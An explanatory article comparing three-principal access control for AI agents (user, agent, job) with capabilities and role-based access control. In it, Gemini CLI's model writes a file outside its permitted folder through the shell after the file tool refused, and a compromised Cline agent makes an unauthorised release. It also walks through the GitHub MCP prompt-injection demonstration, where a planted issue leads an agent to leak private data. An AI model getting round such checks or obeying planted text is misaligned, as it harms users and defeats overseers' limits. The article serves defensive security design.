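# Separate identities for users, agents and jobs: access control for AI agents compared with roles and capabilities

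## Why does it matter whose identity an AI agent's tool call carries?

An AI agent is a deployed program in which a language model chooses which software tools to call. The tools read mail, change files, query databases or spend money, and the systems behind them have to allow or refuse each request. Access control, the part of computer security that deals with such decisions, works with principals, the entities to which an organisation grants rights and attributes actions. For most of its history, a principal was either a person or a fixed piece of software. An agent is harder to classify because it acts for somebody (the user), runs as a particular program, and at any moment is working on one bounded task (the job). Several recent designs treat user, agent and job as three separate principals and allow a tool call only if all three are permitted to make it. They do this because of what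 happens when a call carries only one identity. The best-known example involves GitHub, the service on which programmers store and share code.

*GitHub MCP Exploited*, published by the security firm Invariant Labs in May 2025, describes an attack on agents connected to a GitHub account. The firm's researchers set up an account with several private repositories and a public one that held a small Pacman game. Anyone on GitHub can file an issue (a bug report or request) against a public repository, and the researchers filed one that contained instructions for a language model. Willison reproduces part of the text in a commentary also titled *GitHub MCP Exploited*. In it, the researchers complained that the game's author was not widely recognised, and asked the reader to fix this by reading the README file of every repository the author owned and then adding a chapter of text.

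The account's owner then asked Claude 4 Opus, running in the Claude Desktop application, to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, opened the private repositories and copied what it found into a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public repository, where anyone could read it. The leaked material included the name of a private project and the owner's salary and plan to move to South America.

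This was a demonstration on the researchers' own account, and it leaked private details rather than whole repositories. Invariant Labs also sells the scanning and policy software that it recommends as a defense against such attacks. But the demonstration did not depend on a bug in GitHub's software. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent reached the private data because it worked on the user's account, and Invariant Labs concedes that GitHub could not fix the problem with a patch on its own servers. By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

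In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) describe a coding assistant that logs in with a classic personal access token, a long secret string that stands in for the user's password. (Invariant Labs do not state which kind of token their account used.) Summarising the open issues of one repository requires two read-only tools on that repository, but the token gives the agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, on every repository the user can reach. If every tool applies to every repository, a user with ten repositories gives the agent about 400 pairs of operation and resource for a request that needs two.

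### How a model's output becomes a tool call

A language model produces only text, so a tool call takes several steps, which *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes as a stack. The program around the model, called the host, first shows the model a description of each available tool. The model then writes a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments, such as the name of a repository. The host executes the request and returns the result as text, which the model reads before choosing its next step. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how agents find and call tools, and the paper cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers published in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026.

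In such a system, the host or the tool's own server usually holds the credential, and the model doesn't need to see it. The software attaches the same credential to every request, whether the request came from what the user typed or from something the model read while working.

That second possibility is prompt injection, in which somebody places text where a model will read it to steer the model's actions. The attacker needs no account on the victim's machine and no flaw in the tools. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) write in *Ring-0 by Default* that the system prompt, the user's request, tool output and file contents all reach one model, which cannot tell them apart. Developers train models to resist planted instructions, but in the GitHub demonstration that training failed against a fairly crude text. The demonstration involved one model from May 2025, so it does not show how often a current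 model would fail.

Authentication establishes who is making a request, while authorisation determines whether that request is allowed. Surapani and colleagues stress that an agent may hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a specific action. In the GitHub case, authentication worked because the token was genuine. Authorisation also worked in a narrow sense, since GitHub had to decide whether the account's owner could read their own private repositories, which they could. But the request did not show that an agent was making it, or that the agent's job concerned a different repository.

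### Who may do what: the access matrix

The standard model of authorisation goes back to Butler Lampson, who in 1971 described protection as a matrix. Each row represents a principal, each column represents a resource, and each cell lists the operations that the principal may perform on the resource. Here is a simplified matrix for the GitHub example.

| Principal | Issues of the public repository | Code of the public repository | Private repositories |
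|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | read, write | read, write | read, write |
| Stranger | read, open new ones | read, propose changes | none |
| Job: summarise the open issues | read | none | none |

The third row is hypothetical. The agent has no row either, because it presents the owner's token and GitHub looks up the owner's row. If GitHub had looked up the job's row instead, it would have refused the first read of a private repository, whatever the planted issue had led the model to attempt.

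No real system stores the whole matrix, which would be enormous and mostly empty. An access-control list stores one column, which is kept with the resource and records which principals may do what to it. A capability list stores one row, which is kept with the principal and holds capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and carries the right to use it. A token that stands for a whole account is not a capability in this sense, because the service mainly uses it to determine whose row to consult.

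The design principles that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published in 1975 are the usual authority on two questions the matrix leaves open: how many rights each cell should contain and when a system should check them. Least privilege means that a program or user should hold only the rights needed for the current task. Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every resource, even after a successful login.

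Least privilege has a poor record in practice, even without AI agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used 1% of the permissions they held, and another study that found excess rights in 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows. Excess rights are easy to ignore while nobody uses them, but they are harder to excuse with an agent, because a planted instruction can make the agent use any right it holds, including rights that no legitimate job would use.

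Complete mediation is also hard to achieve, because an agent often has several routes to the same resource and a check on one leaves the others open. Li and colleagues tested this on three coding agents that run in a terminal: Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the project's folder, but in all five runs with a live model, the model wrote the forbidden file through the command shell, four times after the file tool had refused. The model was not under attack and used the shell to finish its task. The check has to sit at an enforcement point, a component outside the model that allows or refuses each tool call, and it has to cover every path to the resource. Li and colleagues argue that a rule written into the prompt cannot enforce this, since the model receives the rule in the same input as the text the rule should control.

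### The confused deputy

Programs misused their rights on somebody else's behalf long before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells what Hardy called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The events had happened about eleven years earlier.

1. Tymshare kept a compiler, the program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a system directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output.
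2. Hardy's team wanted the compiler to record statistics on its own use. To let it write the statistics file, they gave it a licence to write files in its home directory, SYSX.
3. The same directory held BILL, the file with the customers' billing records. Ordinary users had no right to change it.
4. A user ran the compiler and gave BILL as the name of the debugging file.
5. The compiler passed this name to the operating system and asked to open the file for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's rights, found the licence and opened the file.
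6. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy rejected the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse any file outside the user's own directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse file names in SYSX, but the code was written before the directory had that name. Programmers could keep adding such exceptions without ever knowing whether the list was complete.

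A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own rights for someone who lacks them. University of Texas lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, trace the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. It could write in the user's directory because the user had asked it to, and it could write the billing file because the system had given it that right. When it asked to open BILL, it could not specify which authority it was using. The operating system did check access, but the check succeeded because it accepted any right that covered the request.

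Rights like these are called ambient authority. They apply to any request a program makes, without the program having to specify which right it is using. Hardy took the episode as proof that systems need capabilities, which require a program to present a particular right for a particular file.

Li and colleagues call prompt injection a confused deputy in the original sense, and the parallel is close. The agent corresponds to the compiler, the planted issue corresponds to the file name, and the token supplies the ambient authority. Surapani and colleagues make the same connection when they classify prompt injection as a way to bypass authorisation, in which content from a tool's output gains the human user's authority.

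The two cases differ in who the attacker was, which matters for the choice of identity. In Hardy's case, the attacker was the compiler's user, and the compiler had rights he lacked. Checking the user's own rights would have stopped him, because he wasn't allowed to write to BILL. In the GitHub demonstration, the attacker was an outsider, and the agent had exactly the same rights as the person it served. The same check would have passed, because the owner was allowed to read the private repositories. Running a program under its user's identity would therefore have prevented the accident at Tymshare but not the leak at GitHub.

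### Borrowed names and what they hide

Whoever deploys an agent has to choose an identity for its calls, and that choice determines which rights limit each call and which name appears in the log of the service receiving it. The simplest choice is to let the agent use the user's login. A second is a service account, which belongs to no person and which several programs may share. A third is a workload identity, which a company's infrastructure issues to a running application so that other systems can recognise it. Finally, the agent can have an identity of its own, separate from the application and from every user.

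| Identity on the call | Named in the log | Missing from the log | Rights that limit the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's own login | the person | that an agent acted, which agent, which job | all that the person may do |
| Shared service account | the account | the person, which of several programs, the job | all that any program on the account needs |
| Workload identity | the application | the person, the job, and the agent if the application runs several | all that the application needs |
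| Dedicated agent identity | the agent | the person and the job | all that the agent needs across its jobs |

An operator can record the missing names somewhere else, but an investigator must then match two sets of records. The service also still made its access decision without those names.

An agent that uses its user's own login creates the most awkward accountability problem. A service that records only the account would attribute the pull request in the GitHub demonstration to the account's owner, even though it disclosed that person's own salary. A shared account avoids attributing the agent's actions to one person, but makes it hard to tell who requested them. Parkinson and colleagues report that industry guidance recommends a dedicated identity for every agent, but this alone doesn't prevent the problem that occurred at Tymshare. Suppose a company runs one agent for its whole finance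 department, and the agent needs the payroll file when it works for the head of payroll. If the file server checks only the agent's identity, a junior clerk can get the file by asking the agent for it, much as the compiler's user got at the billing records.

Some evidence on what organisations actually do comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, which surveyed 228 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, reports how their organisations represent an agent when it performs an action. Respondents could give several answers:

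| Identity the agent uses | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Application or workload identity | 52% |
| Shared or generic service account | 43% |
| Dedicated identity for the agent | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

The shares add up to 174%, so many organisations use more than one method. The smaller differences are unreliable, since even a perfectly random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, also paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. The counts of which identity people use seem to me less likely to be biased by this than the answers to questions that asked respondents to agree that agents bring new dangers (74% agreed that agents often receive more access than they need).

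This interest is probably less likely to have skewed the counts of which identity people use than the answers to questions that asked respondents to agree that agents bring new dangers. For instance, 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than they need.

A second question asked what determines an agent's access. The most common answer was predefined rules or automation logic (25%), followed by the permissions of the human making the request (23%). Only 18% named the agent's own permissions. Twice as many organisations give an agent its own identity as base access on the agent's own permissions. This comparison is rough because the two questions differ in form, but it suggests that agents often have their own identity without a row in the access matrix that lists their rights.

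Only 32% of organisations said they could very clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a human's. Baron summarises this as 68% being unable to clearly distinguish them, which overstates the result by dropping the word "very". However, 69% agreed, most of them only somewhat, that they could trace an agent's action back to its context or initiator. Many organisations therefore seem to have partial records.

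Li and colleagues took 116 protection and management mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looked for the counterpart of each in deployed agents. An operating system gives every process a user identity, on which its other checks rely. Li and colleagues recorded this mechanism as missing for agents, because the agent acts as the user and has no independent principal. Actions that result from user requests, tool output, files and add-on skills all carry the user's full authority.

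That verdict comes from their analysis of documentation and design, not from an experiment, and it mainly concerns coding agents that run on a developer's machine. It is compatible with the finding that 36% of surveyed organisations issue dedicated identities, no doubt often to other kinds of agents. In their experiments, when one of the three coding agents started a sub-agent, the sub-agent could write outside the project's folder if and only if its parent could, in all 45 runs. Claude Code and Codex CLI could also rewrite their own transcripts in their most permissive mode, so an agent's transcript is a poor substitute for names missing from the service's log.

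Instead of adding a new principal, the user could give the agent a narrower credential. Parkinson and colleagues consider a token that permits only reading, and only in the one repository. It would have prevented the GitHub leak, but the user's next request may be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that may concern another repository. The user must then either issue a new token for every request or broaden the token until it covers them all. Approval prompts are of limited help. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor whose users approved 93% of the prompts from its coding agent.

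Invariant Labs proposed a different rule: an agent may work with only one repository per session. The enforcement software compares each call with the earlier ones and refuses any that names a second repository. Under this rule, the agent could have read the planted issue but not opened the private repositories. The limit applies to the session and could not have been set by listing the owner's or the agent's rights, because both may have good reason to open those repositories on another day.

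## How is a tool call tied to a user, an agent and a job?

The three-principal model treats the job as a principal, with its own row in the access matrix for limits such as Invariant Labs' one-repository rule. The enforcement point checks the rows for the user, the agent and the job before it allows a call.

Write U for the set of operations on particular resources that the user may perform, A for the agent's set and J for the job's. A call c passes only if

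c ∈ U ∩ A ∩ J

and only if its cost fits what remains of the user's budget, the agent's budget and the job's budget. (A budget limits a total, such as money spent or calls made.) A single refusal stops the call. Different people write the three sets of rights, and the sets last for very different periods.

| Principal | Who sets its rights | How long they usually last |
|---|---|---|
| User | owners of the resources and administrators of staff accounts | as long as the person holds the post |
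| Agent | the organisation that deploys it | until that organisation changes or retires the deployment |
| Job | whoever writes the template for that kind of work, or software that derives the rights from the request | from the start of the job to its end, often minutes |

The first two sets overlap, but neither contains the other. Surapani and colleagues point out that a user may ask for something the deploying organisation prohibits, and that the organisation may give an agent tools that some of its users have no right to use.

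The job's set comes from an older idea called task-based access control, which *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025) states formally. One function maps a task t to the tools it needs, and another maps t and each tool s to the necessary operations, such as reading or writing. The authorisation is the set of all the resulting pairs:

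Π = {(s, tx) : s ∈ τ_tools(t), tx ∈ τ_trans(t, s)}

It lasts from the start of the task to its end. The formula depends only on the task, and the model's basic entities are agents, tasks, tools and operations, not users. Two employees with different rights would therefore get the same permissions if they started the same task, unless something else checks the employees.

Organisations rarely set people's rights at this level. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that issuing people new permissions for every task would take too much labour, so companies settled for permissions by role. An agent's task arrives as text that software can read, so software can compute the permissions when it assigns the work. In *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026), a language model drafts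 a short-lived grant from the user's request, the workflow's instructions, the tool descriptions and the runtime environment. A conventional program then checks the draft, which may give the agent less authority than the user has but never more. This check is essential because a planted instruction could steer the model that drafts the grant as easily as the model that uses it.

### Why the rule takes the intersection

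If an enforcement point accepted a call whenever the user, the agent or the job had the right to make it, it would be applying the union of their rights. This would repeat the accident at Tymshare, where the compiler's licence was enough by itself. If adding a principal changes the permitted rights, it expands them under a union and reduces them under an intersection.

An agent can accidentally end up with the union of its user's permissions and its own, a policy hardly anyone would write on purpose. This happens in practice when the agent holds both its user's token and its own service account, and can retry a refused call with the other credential.

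### Dana's invoices

Dana works in a finance department and asks its agent to pay the September invoices from X, an approved supplier. She may read invoices, edit supplier records and pay approved suppliers, but she may not read payroll. The agent may read invoices and pay approved suppliers. It may also read payroll because it works for the head of payroll too, but it may not edit supplier records because the company wants a person to handle changes of bank details. The job runs from a loosely written template that allows access to payroll, supplier records and the September invoices, as well as payments to X.

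Reading the September invoices and paying X are the only two actions in all three sets. Suppose one of the invoices contains planted text with four instructions, and the model follows them all.

| Call the model makes | Dana's rights | Agent's rights | Job's rights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read payroll | refuse | allow | allow | refused |
| Enter new bank details for X | allow | refuse | allow | refused |
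| Pay €1,500 to Y, another approved supplier | allow | allow | refuse | refused |
| Pay €1,900 to X on an inflated invoice | allow | allow | allow | rights allow it |

Each of the three refusals depends on checking a different principal. Without the check on Dana, the system would disclose payroll; without the check on the agent, it would change the bank details; and without the check on the job, it would pay Y.

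The example depends on the loose template. A template that listed only the invoices and payments to X would have been enough to block the first three calls, and if every template were that exact, the other two sets would add nothing. But a company writes a template once and uses it for many jobs. The payroll entry may be appropriate when the head of payroll starts the same kind of job, so a shared template can be wider than a particular user's rights without being a mistake.

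Rights don't help with the fourth call, because a right to pay X covers an inflated invoice as well as a correct one. A low enough budget limit might stop the payment, as might checking the invoice against the original order.

Requiring three principals to permit a call does not mean that three parties review it, either. A job counts as a principal because it can hold rights and a log can record its number beside every call, but it cannot examine a payment and object to it. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) separates what a system can bring about from how many participants must act together to do it. In Codex, for instance, switching from approval to full access raised the number of possible outcomes only from 597 to 599 of the 599 tested, but the share of all 599 that the model could bring about alone rose from 53% to 100%. The three-principal rule reduces the range of outcomes,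 but the agent can still act alone within that range unless somebody adds an approval step.

A real case resembles the attempted payment to Y. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) describes an agent in the Cline project, which makes a coding tool with millions of users. The agent's only task was to sort incoming issues, but it shared broad credentials with the pipeline that releases the software. Somebody compromised the agent through prompt injection, which led to an unauthorised release of a package for the tool. Sorting issues does not require the right to publish, so a job-level set could have refused that step even though the credentials allowed it. The paper itself studies agents that no one has attacked, and argues that an agent should respect the limits of its assignment even where nothing technical enforces them. That is reasonable to want from a model, but the Cline agent was under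 an attacker's influence.

### Compound principals

The idea that a request can come from a combination of principals is much older than language models. In *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992) described work at Digital Equipment Corporation, where a person might send a request to a file server through a program on a workstation that the server did not fully trust. They wanted the server to treat the request as coming from "Abadi working through a remote machine" rather than just "Abadi".

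Their theory rests on a relation called "speaks for". A speaks for B if, whenever A says something, others may conclude that B says it too. A terminal speaks for the person typing at it, and an encryption key speaks for its owner. Because the relation covers everything A says, Lampson and colleagues also mention narrower versions, such as one limited to read requests or to requests about one file.

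A user who let a program speak for her without limit would be handing over all her authority. For delegation they therefore introduced another kind of principal, written "B for A", which means B acting on behalf of A. With Dana as A and an accounting program as B, Lampson and colleagues establish it as follows, where B|A stands for "B quoting A":

1. Dana states that the program, when it quotes her, speaks for "the program for Dana". In symbols, A says (B|A ⇒ B for A).
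2. The program accepts by making the same statement while quoting Dana: B|A says (B|A ⇒ B for A).
3. By an axiom of the theory, Dana and the program quoting her jointly speak for the compound principal: A ∧ B|A ⇒ B for A. Since both have made the statement, the compound principal counts as having made it.
4. A principal may appoint others to speak for it. The server can therefore treat later requests in which the program quotes Dana as coming from "the program for Dana".

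The user and the program must both consent because both contribute authority. Without Dana's consent, any program could claim to act for her. The need for the program's consent is less obvious, but Lampson and colleagues insist on it because a program that accepts adds its own authority to the user's, and it shouldn't do that by accident. Hardy's compiler did more or less that when it opened the billing file.

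In Lampson and colleagues' worked example, the request comes from "WS as Taos as Accounting for bwl", which means a workstation running the Taos operating system and an accounting program for the user bwl. The word "as" marks a role, which a principal adopts to limit its own authority. Access lists can also combine conditions. To keep viruses away from a file, an owner could require both a certified program on a trusted machine and a trusted person, which is already the intersection of two of the three sets. Neither example identifies the job. The notation could probably express it as a role that the user adopts for one piece of work ("the program for Dana as September invoices"), but Lampson and colleagues did not use it that way.

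Compound principals can also give a user and a program together a right that neither has alone, which the three-principal rule cannot do. The 1992 system compares compound principals part by part, and only when they have the same number of parts, so a file that lists bwl alone does not admit the accounting program acting for bwl. The owner has to list the combination. The Tymshare compiler needed a combined right like this for its statistics file, which ordinary users could not write. A strict intersection of rights would have protected the billing records but also blocked the statistics. An operator can get round this by giving every user the right to one narrow operation, such as adding a usage record, or by running the statistics as a separate job under the company's own authority.

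Listing combinations also takes work. A company with 1,000 users, 20 agents and 50 kinds of job needs 1,070 sets of rights under the three-principal rule, but there are a million possible combinations. Groups would reduce that number considerably, though somebody would still have to decide which combinations to list.

Current identity systems often lose part of the combination of user, agent and job. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes the "acting principal", the agent that makes the call, from the "composite principal", the whole chain through which the agent received its authority. According to the paper, the usual method for a program to act on a user's behalf under OAuth, the common standard for delegated access on the web, keeps only the last step of that chain.

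### One call through the Agent Access Model

Cloudflare, a company that sells network and security services, published a design in August 2026 that computes nearly the same intersection. Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, uses "agent" for a single run and "agent service" for the deployed program behind it, so his agent service corresponds to the agent in the three-principal model and his task to the job. His example is a finance agent that compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers every night and posts a summary. One read of a ledger goes through these steps:

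1. **Template.** Long before the run, a person defines what this kind of job may do: fetch the processor's report, read two named ledgers, use one support operation for exceptions and post one fixed type of summary to the finance channel.
2. **Ceiling.** The scheduler starts the job. Before any of the agent's own logic runs, an access engine intersects the template with the rights of the principal who initiated the job and with those of the agent service, and then applies the policies of the resource owners. The result is the job's ceiling, which here lasts ten minutes.
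3. **Credential.** An identity broker exchanges the service's broad identity for a short-lived token. The token encodes "agent X, acting for principal H, to do task T" and expires no later than the job.
4. **Key.** The broker binds the token to a secret key held by the harness, the software that carries out the model's tool calls. Someone who steals the token cannot use it without the key, and the model never receives the key.
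5. **Exact request.** The model asks to read a ledger. An adapter in the harness writes out the complete request, with the operation, the resource, the customer account, the recipient and any arguments that affect its scope, and freezes it.
6. **Decision.** The access engine compares the frozen request with the ceiling. If the request passes, the adapter executes that same version, and a log outside the model's control records the job, the principal and the result.

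Freezing the request matters because DPoP, the standard that ties tokens to keys, doesn't protect the request's body. DPoP makes the harness sign each request, but the signature covers only the web address and the type of request, such as reading or submitting. A payment request would typically carry the payee and the amount in the body. If software could alter the request after the check but before execution, the engine might approve a payment to X while the bank received one to Y, and both could carry a valid signature.

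The key protects against a thief, but a deceived model can still use the token through the harness for anything under the ceiling. The design therefore relies mainly on keeping the ceiling low. Nobody can raise it during the job, not even a person who approves the request, but a separate mechanism can lower it. Broader rights require a new job. Silverlock also places a second check on the network, so that a program started by the agent cannot bypass the harness by opening its own connection.

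Templates keep administration manageable because their number grows with the kinds of job, not the number of runs. They will still be wrong at first, so Silverlock proposes comparing them with what jobs do, then suggesting that a policy owner remove a right that many successful runs never used, or add one whose refusal often coincides with failed work. Repeated refusals alone don't justify adding a right, because an attacker could repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine. Approved changes apply only to later jobs.

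This is a reference architecture, and Silverlock reports no measurements of it. Standards exist for exchanging tokens and binding them to keys, but not for the templates or the ceiling, so each organisation would have to build those itself.

### When the user's rights change during the job

Suppose Dana's job starts at 9:00 with a ten-minute limit, and at 9:04 her manager withdraws her right to pay suppliers. The engine computed the job's permission ceiling while she still had that right, so the agent can go on paying X until 9:10. Silverlock's rule for renewing a credential requires a check of the original ceiling and of anything the job has lost since, and renewal cannot extend the job beyond its maximum lifetime. The rule does not mention rechecking the user's rights.

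A check just before the change takes effect closes most of this gap. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* gives the example of an employee, Emily, who asks an assistant for access to a customer's dashboard. The workflow records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the one action she has confirmed, which is to submit one request for viewing access. Someone else later approves the request. Before access is granted, a separate service checks that Emily is still eligible and that the approver still has authority over the dashboard. If Emily has since stopped working on that customer's account, the workflow pauses.

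Checking only current rights can also let through a call that should fail. Suppose that at 9:04 Dana instead takes over from the sick head of payroll and gains the right to read payroll. The agent already has that right and the loose template allows it, so the system would now allow the planted request for payroll. A call at time t should therefore pass only if it is within both the ceiling fixed at the start of the job and the rights that the user and the agent each hold at time t. Withdrawals of rights then take effect immediately, but new rights apply only from the next job.

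A live check requires a lookup on every call, and the job stops whenever the directory of rights is unavailable. To avoid this, Lampson and colleagues accepted a delay before changes to rights took effect. They kept the results of earlier checks and let delegations expire after about 30 minutes, when the program had to request a new one. Checking a certificate took 15 milliseconds on their machines, so refreshing one every half hour used less than 0.001% of a machine's time. Much shorter lifetimes would take little computing time today. Half an hour is a long time for an agent that can make a payment every few seconds, and it seems sensible to reserve the live check for calls that are hard to undo.

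*AgentCap* (2026) issues a signed token for each approved call, tied to the action, the resource, the agent, the session and a declared purpose. The model supplies the purpose, so the system does not treat it as proof of good intentions. Tying the token to a purpose only prevents the agent from using it for a different one. Because each call needs its own decision, the policy engine can detect changes in a user's rights, provided that it checks them.

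Refusing an agent's calls, even promptly, does not undo what is already under way. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) lists what can survive a token's revocation: credentials derived from the token, permissions cached by other systems, and work a service has already accepted. If the agent placed Dana's payment in the bank's queue at 9:03, refusing further calls at 9:04 leaves the payment there. An operator who wants to stop it needs a way to cancel it at the bank.

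### Jobs that start without a user

Silverlock's nightly agent runs when no one is logged in, but the rule still needs a set U. The 1992 system had the same problem with batch jobs, which keep running after the user has gone home. Lampson and colleagues suggested a service that would keep renewing the job's credentials on the user's behalf, but said they had not worked out the details.

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives a more developed answer in a framework called AgentBound. The user signs a standing delegation that names the agent, the widest scope it may have, how often it should run and an end date. The standing delegation only permits the runtime to create a short-lived delegation for each run, and cannot itself be used as a credential for a tool call. If Dana set up a nightly run this way, each night's job would have its own rights and its own log entry.

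Other work lasts too long for a single short-lived credential. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes an agent that sets up a new employee over days or weeks, ordering equipment from one department and creating accounts in another. It argues that such an agent needs a durable identity distinct from the user who started it, and a way to reach the right person for approval without stopping all its other work. But anyone who captured that identity could act across several systems for weeks. Revoking one token would not stop them, so the organisation would have to remove the identity from every connected system at once. AgentBound's arrangement looks safer for work that divides naturally into runs, but an onboarding job does not divide so easily and would have to renew its rights at intervals.

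Neither arrangement settles what should happen when Dana leaves the company. If her nightly job depends on her current rights, it stops when her account closes, perhaps without anybody noticing until the suppliers complain. If it depends on the finance department's standing authority, it continues, but no particular person is responsible for it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks organisations to decide in advance whether credentials expire, pass to someone else or need a new authorisation when an agent keeps running after the session that started it ends. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends linking every agent's identity to a named owner who is accountable for it. A company could also name an owner for each standing authority, so that the job is limited by the department's rights and the owner is accountable for how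 they are used.

An agent in a shared channel has the opposite problem, because it has several users at once. If Alice may see revenue data and Bob may not, the agent can keep a separate job for each or limit itself to what both may see. Silverlock's model covers only jobs with one effective authority, fixed before they start, and he says he is not comfortable claiming that anyone can build the shared-channel case end to end today.

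### Who has published the rule

Silverlock's ceiling comes close to the three-principal rule, since it intersects the rights of a user, a deployed agent and a job. However, he does not describe the task as a principal, and his ceiling has no separate budget for each of the three. In the documentation of OpenFGA, an open-source authorisation system, the agent is a principal alongside the user, with its own permissions on projects and issues. Task limits are separate, and the documentation recommends general limits on the agent even where task limits exist. Thinklio, a small agent product, checks each request at the level of the user, the agent, the assignment and the individual step, and the step-level check includes the budget. This may be the nearest match in structure, but its checks are described as levels of authorisation, not as principals.

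*Agenra* (2026) has the most explicit treatment of separate limits. Every effect of a tool call must be allowed by both the user's list of permissions and an independent list of limits for the application. Each list keeps its own count of uses, so if the user's list allows two emails and the application's allows one, the system rejects the second email. Both lists belong to a contract for one task, so the task sets the scope for the two principals but is not itself a principal.

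*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) names three principals: a user, a service (the software that runs the agent) and an administrator. It uses signed messages to establish which user is active. The user may also be a designated system identity, which would cover scheduled work. The hierarchy that Surapani and colleagues propose has five layers of principals, from the human user to the tool, and the task appears only as the scope of what the user delegated. None of these publications names the user, the agent and the job as its three principals, so the exact rule does not seem to have a single author.

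There is also a serious case for giving the agent no rights of its own. Harness, which sells software for building and releasing programs, takes this approach. Its agents log in as the user who triggered them. The system creates a token for each run, limits it to part of the user's rights and deletes it afterwards. NVIDIA's *Enterprise Tool Access Model* likewise limits the agent to a subset of its user's permissions, with no separate authority. This avoids the payroll problem because the agent has no access that Dana lacks. Administrators also have one fewer set of rights to maintain.

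But an agent's set can limit access without granting any. In Dana's case, only the agent's set kept the agent from changing a supplier's bank details, and without it the company would have to put that prohibition into every template. Harness's choice also brings back the accountability problem of borrowed logins, because its agents leave the same audit trail as their users.

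## Can role-based access control do the same work?

Harness and NVIDIA can derive an agent's rights from its user's because somebody has already decided what each user may do. Large organisations usually make that decision through role-based access control (RBAC), in which an administrator attaches permissions to a role, such as "finance clerk", and assigns the role to people. NIST's *RBAC Library*, a reading list from the American standards institute, traces the formal model to a 1992 paper by David Ferraiolo and Richard Kuhn. If roles could express the three-principal rule, a company could control its agents with software and routines it already has.

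### Users, roles and sessions

Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, define a family of models, the simplest of which has four parts:

- **Users** are normally people, though Sandhu and colleagues say the concept could extend to autonomous agents such as robots.
- **Roles** are functions or titles within an organisation. A role is a standing position, so it differs from a job in the sense of one piece of work.
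- **Permissions** are approvals to perform particular operations on particular objects.
- **Sessions** are periods in which one user activates some or all of their roles.

User assignment records which users have which roles, and permission assignment (PA) records which roles carry which permissions. Both are many-to-many relations. The permissions available in a session s are

P(s) = ⋃ { p : (p, r) ∈ PA }, taken over every role r active in s

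and the active roles must be among those assigned to the session's user.

A session already resembles a job in that it has a start and an end, belongs to the same user throughout, and can carry fewer permissions than that user has. Suppose Dana's company splits her rights between an "invoice payer" role and a "supplier records" role. She could start the agent's session with only the first role active. The system would then block the planted instruction to change X's bank details, even though Dana herself is allowed to change them.

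However, a session gets all the permissions of any role it activates. If "invoice payer" covers every approved supplier, no choice of active roles will limit the session to X. In the basic model, users can also switch their roles on and off at any time. This is reasonable when a person is at the keyboard, but an agent that controls Dana's session could activate "supplier records" if an invoice contained an instruction to do so. To prevent this, software outside the basic model would have to lock the active roles when the session starts.

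*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system called Skilder that works much like role activation. The agent starts with a catalogue of roles and learns the one its task requires, and a router blocks any call to a tool outside the roles it has learned. An agent that has learned only first-line support cannot call an administrator's tool, even if the user insists. But because the agent itself learns the roles, the block is only as strong as the limits on which roles it can learn.

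Sandhu and colleagues add role hierarchies and constraints to the basic model. In a role hierarchy, a senior role inherits the permissions of the roles below it, so a physician may do everything a health-care provider may do. Constraints limit which assignments are allowed. The best-known constraint, separation of duty, makes certain roles mutually exclusive. For example, the same person cannot be both purchasing manager and accounts payable manager, because holding both roles would make fraud easier. A weaker version lets someone hold both roles but not activate them at the same time.

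Agents can break separation of duty by accident. Sandhu and colleagues warn that such constraints fail if one person has two user identifiers. If Dana approves an invoice and her agent then pays it under a separate identity, the system counts two users, even though Dana initiated both actions. To apply the constraint correctly, the system would need a record of whom the agent is working for.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* tests a related constraint, which bans certain combinations of permissions. One rule bans combining permission to read uploaded files with permission to send web requests, since an agent with both could leak a document. The test used 600 legitimate tasks from a synthetic company with six departments. When the rules applied to each department's whole role, they blocked 57 tasks, but 56 of those did not need both of the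 permissions that triggered the ban. In the data and analytics department alone, 28 of 90 tasks were blocked. When the rules instead applied to the permissions that a classifier had selected for each task, they blocked none of the 100 tasks in the test set. The roles were too broad to show which permissions an agent would use together.

### Dana's agent under two roles

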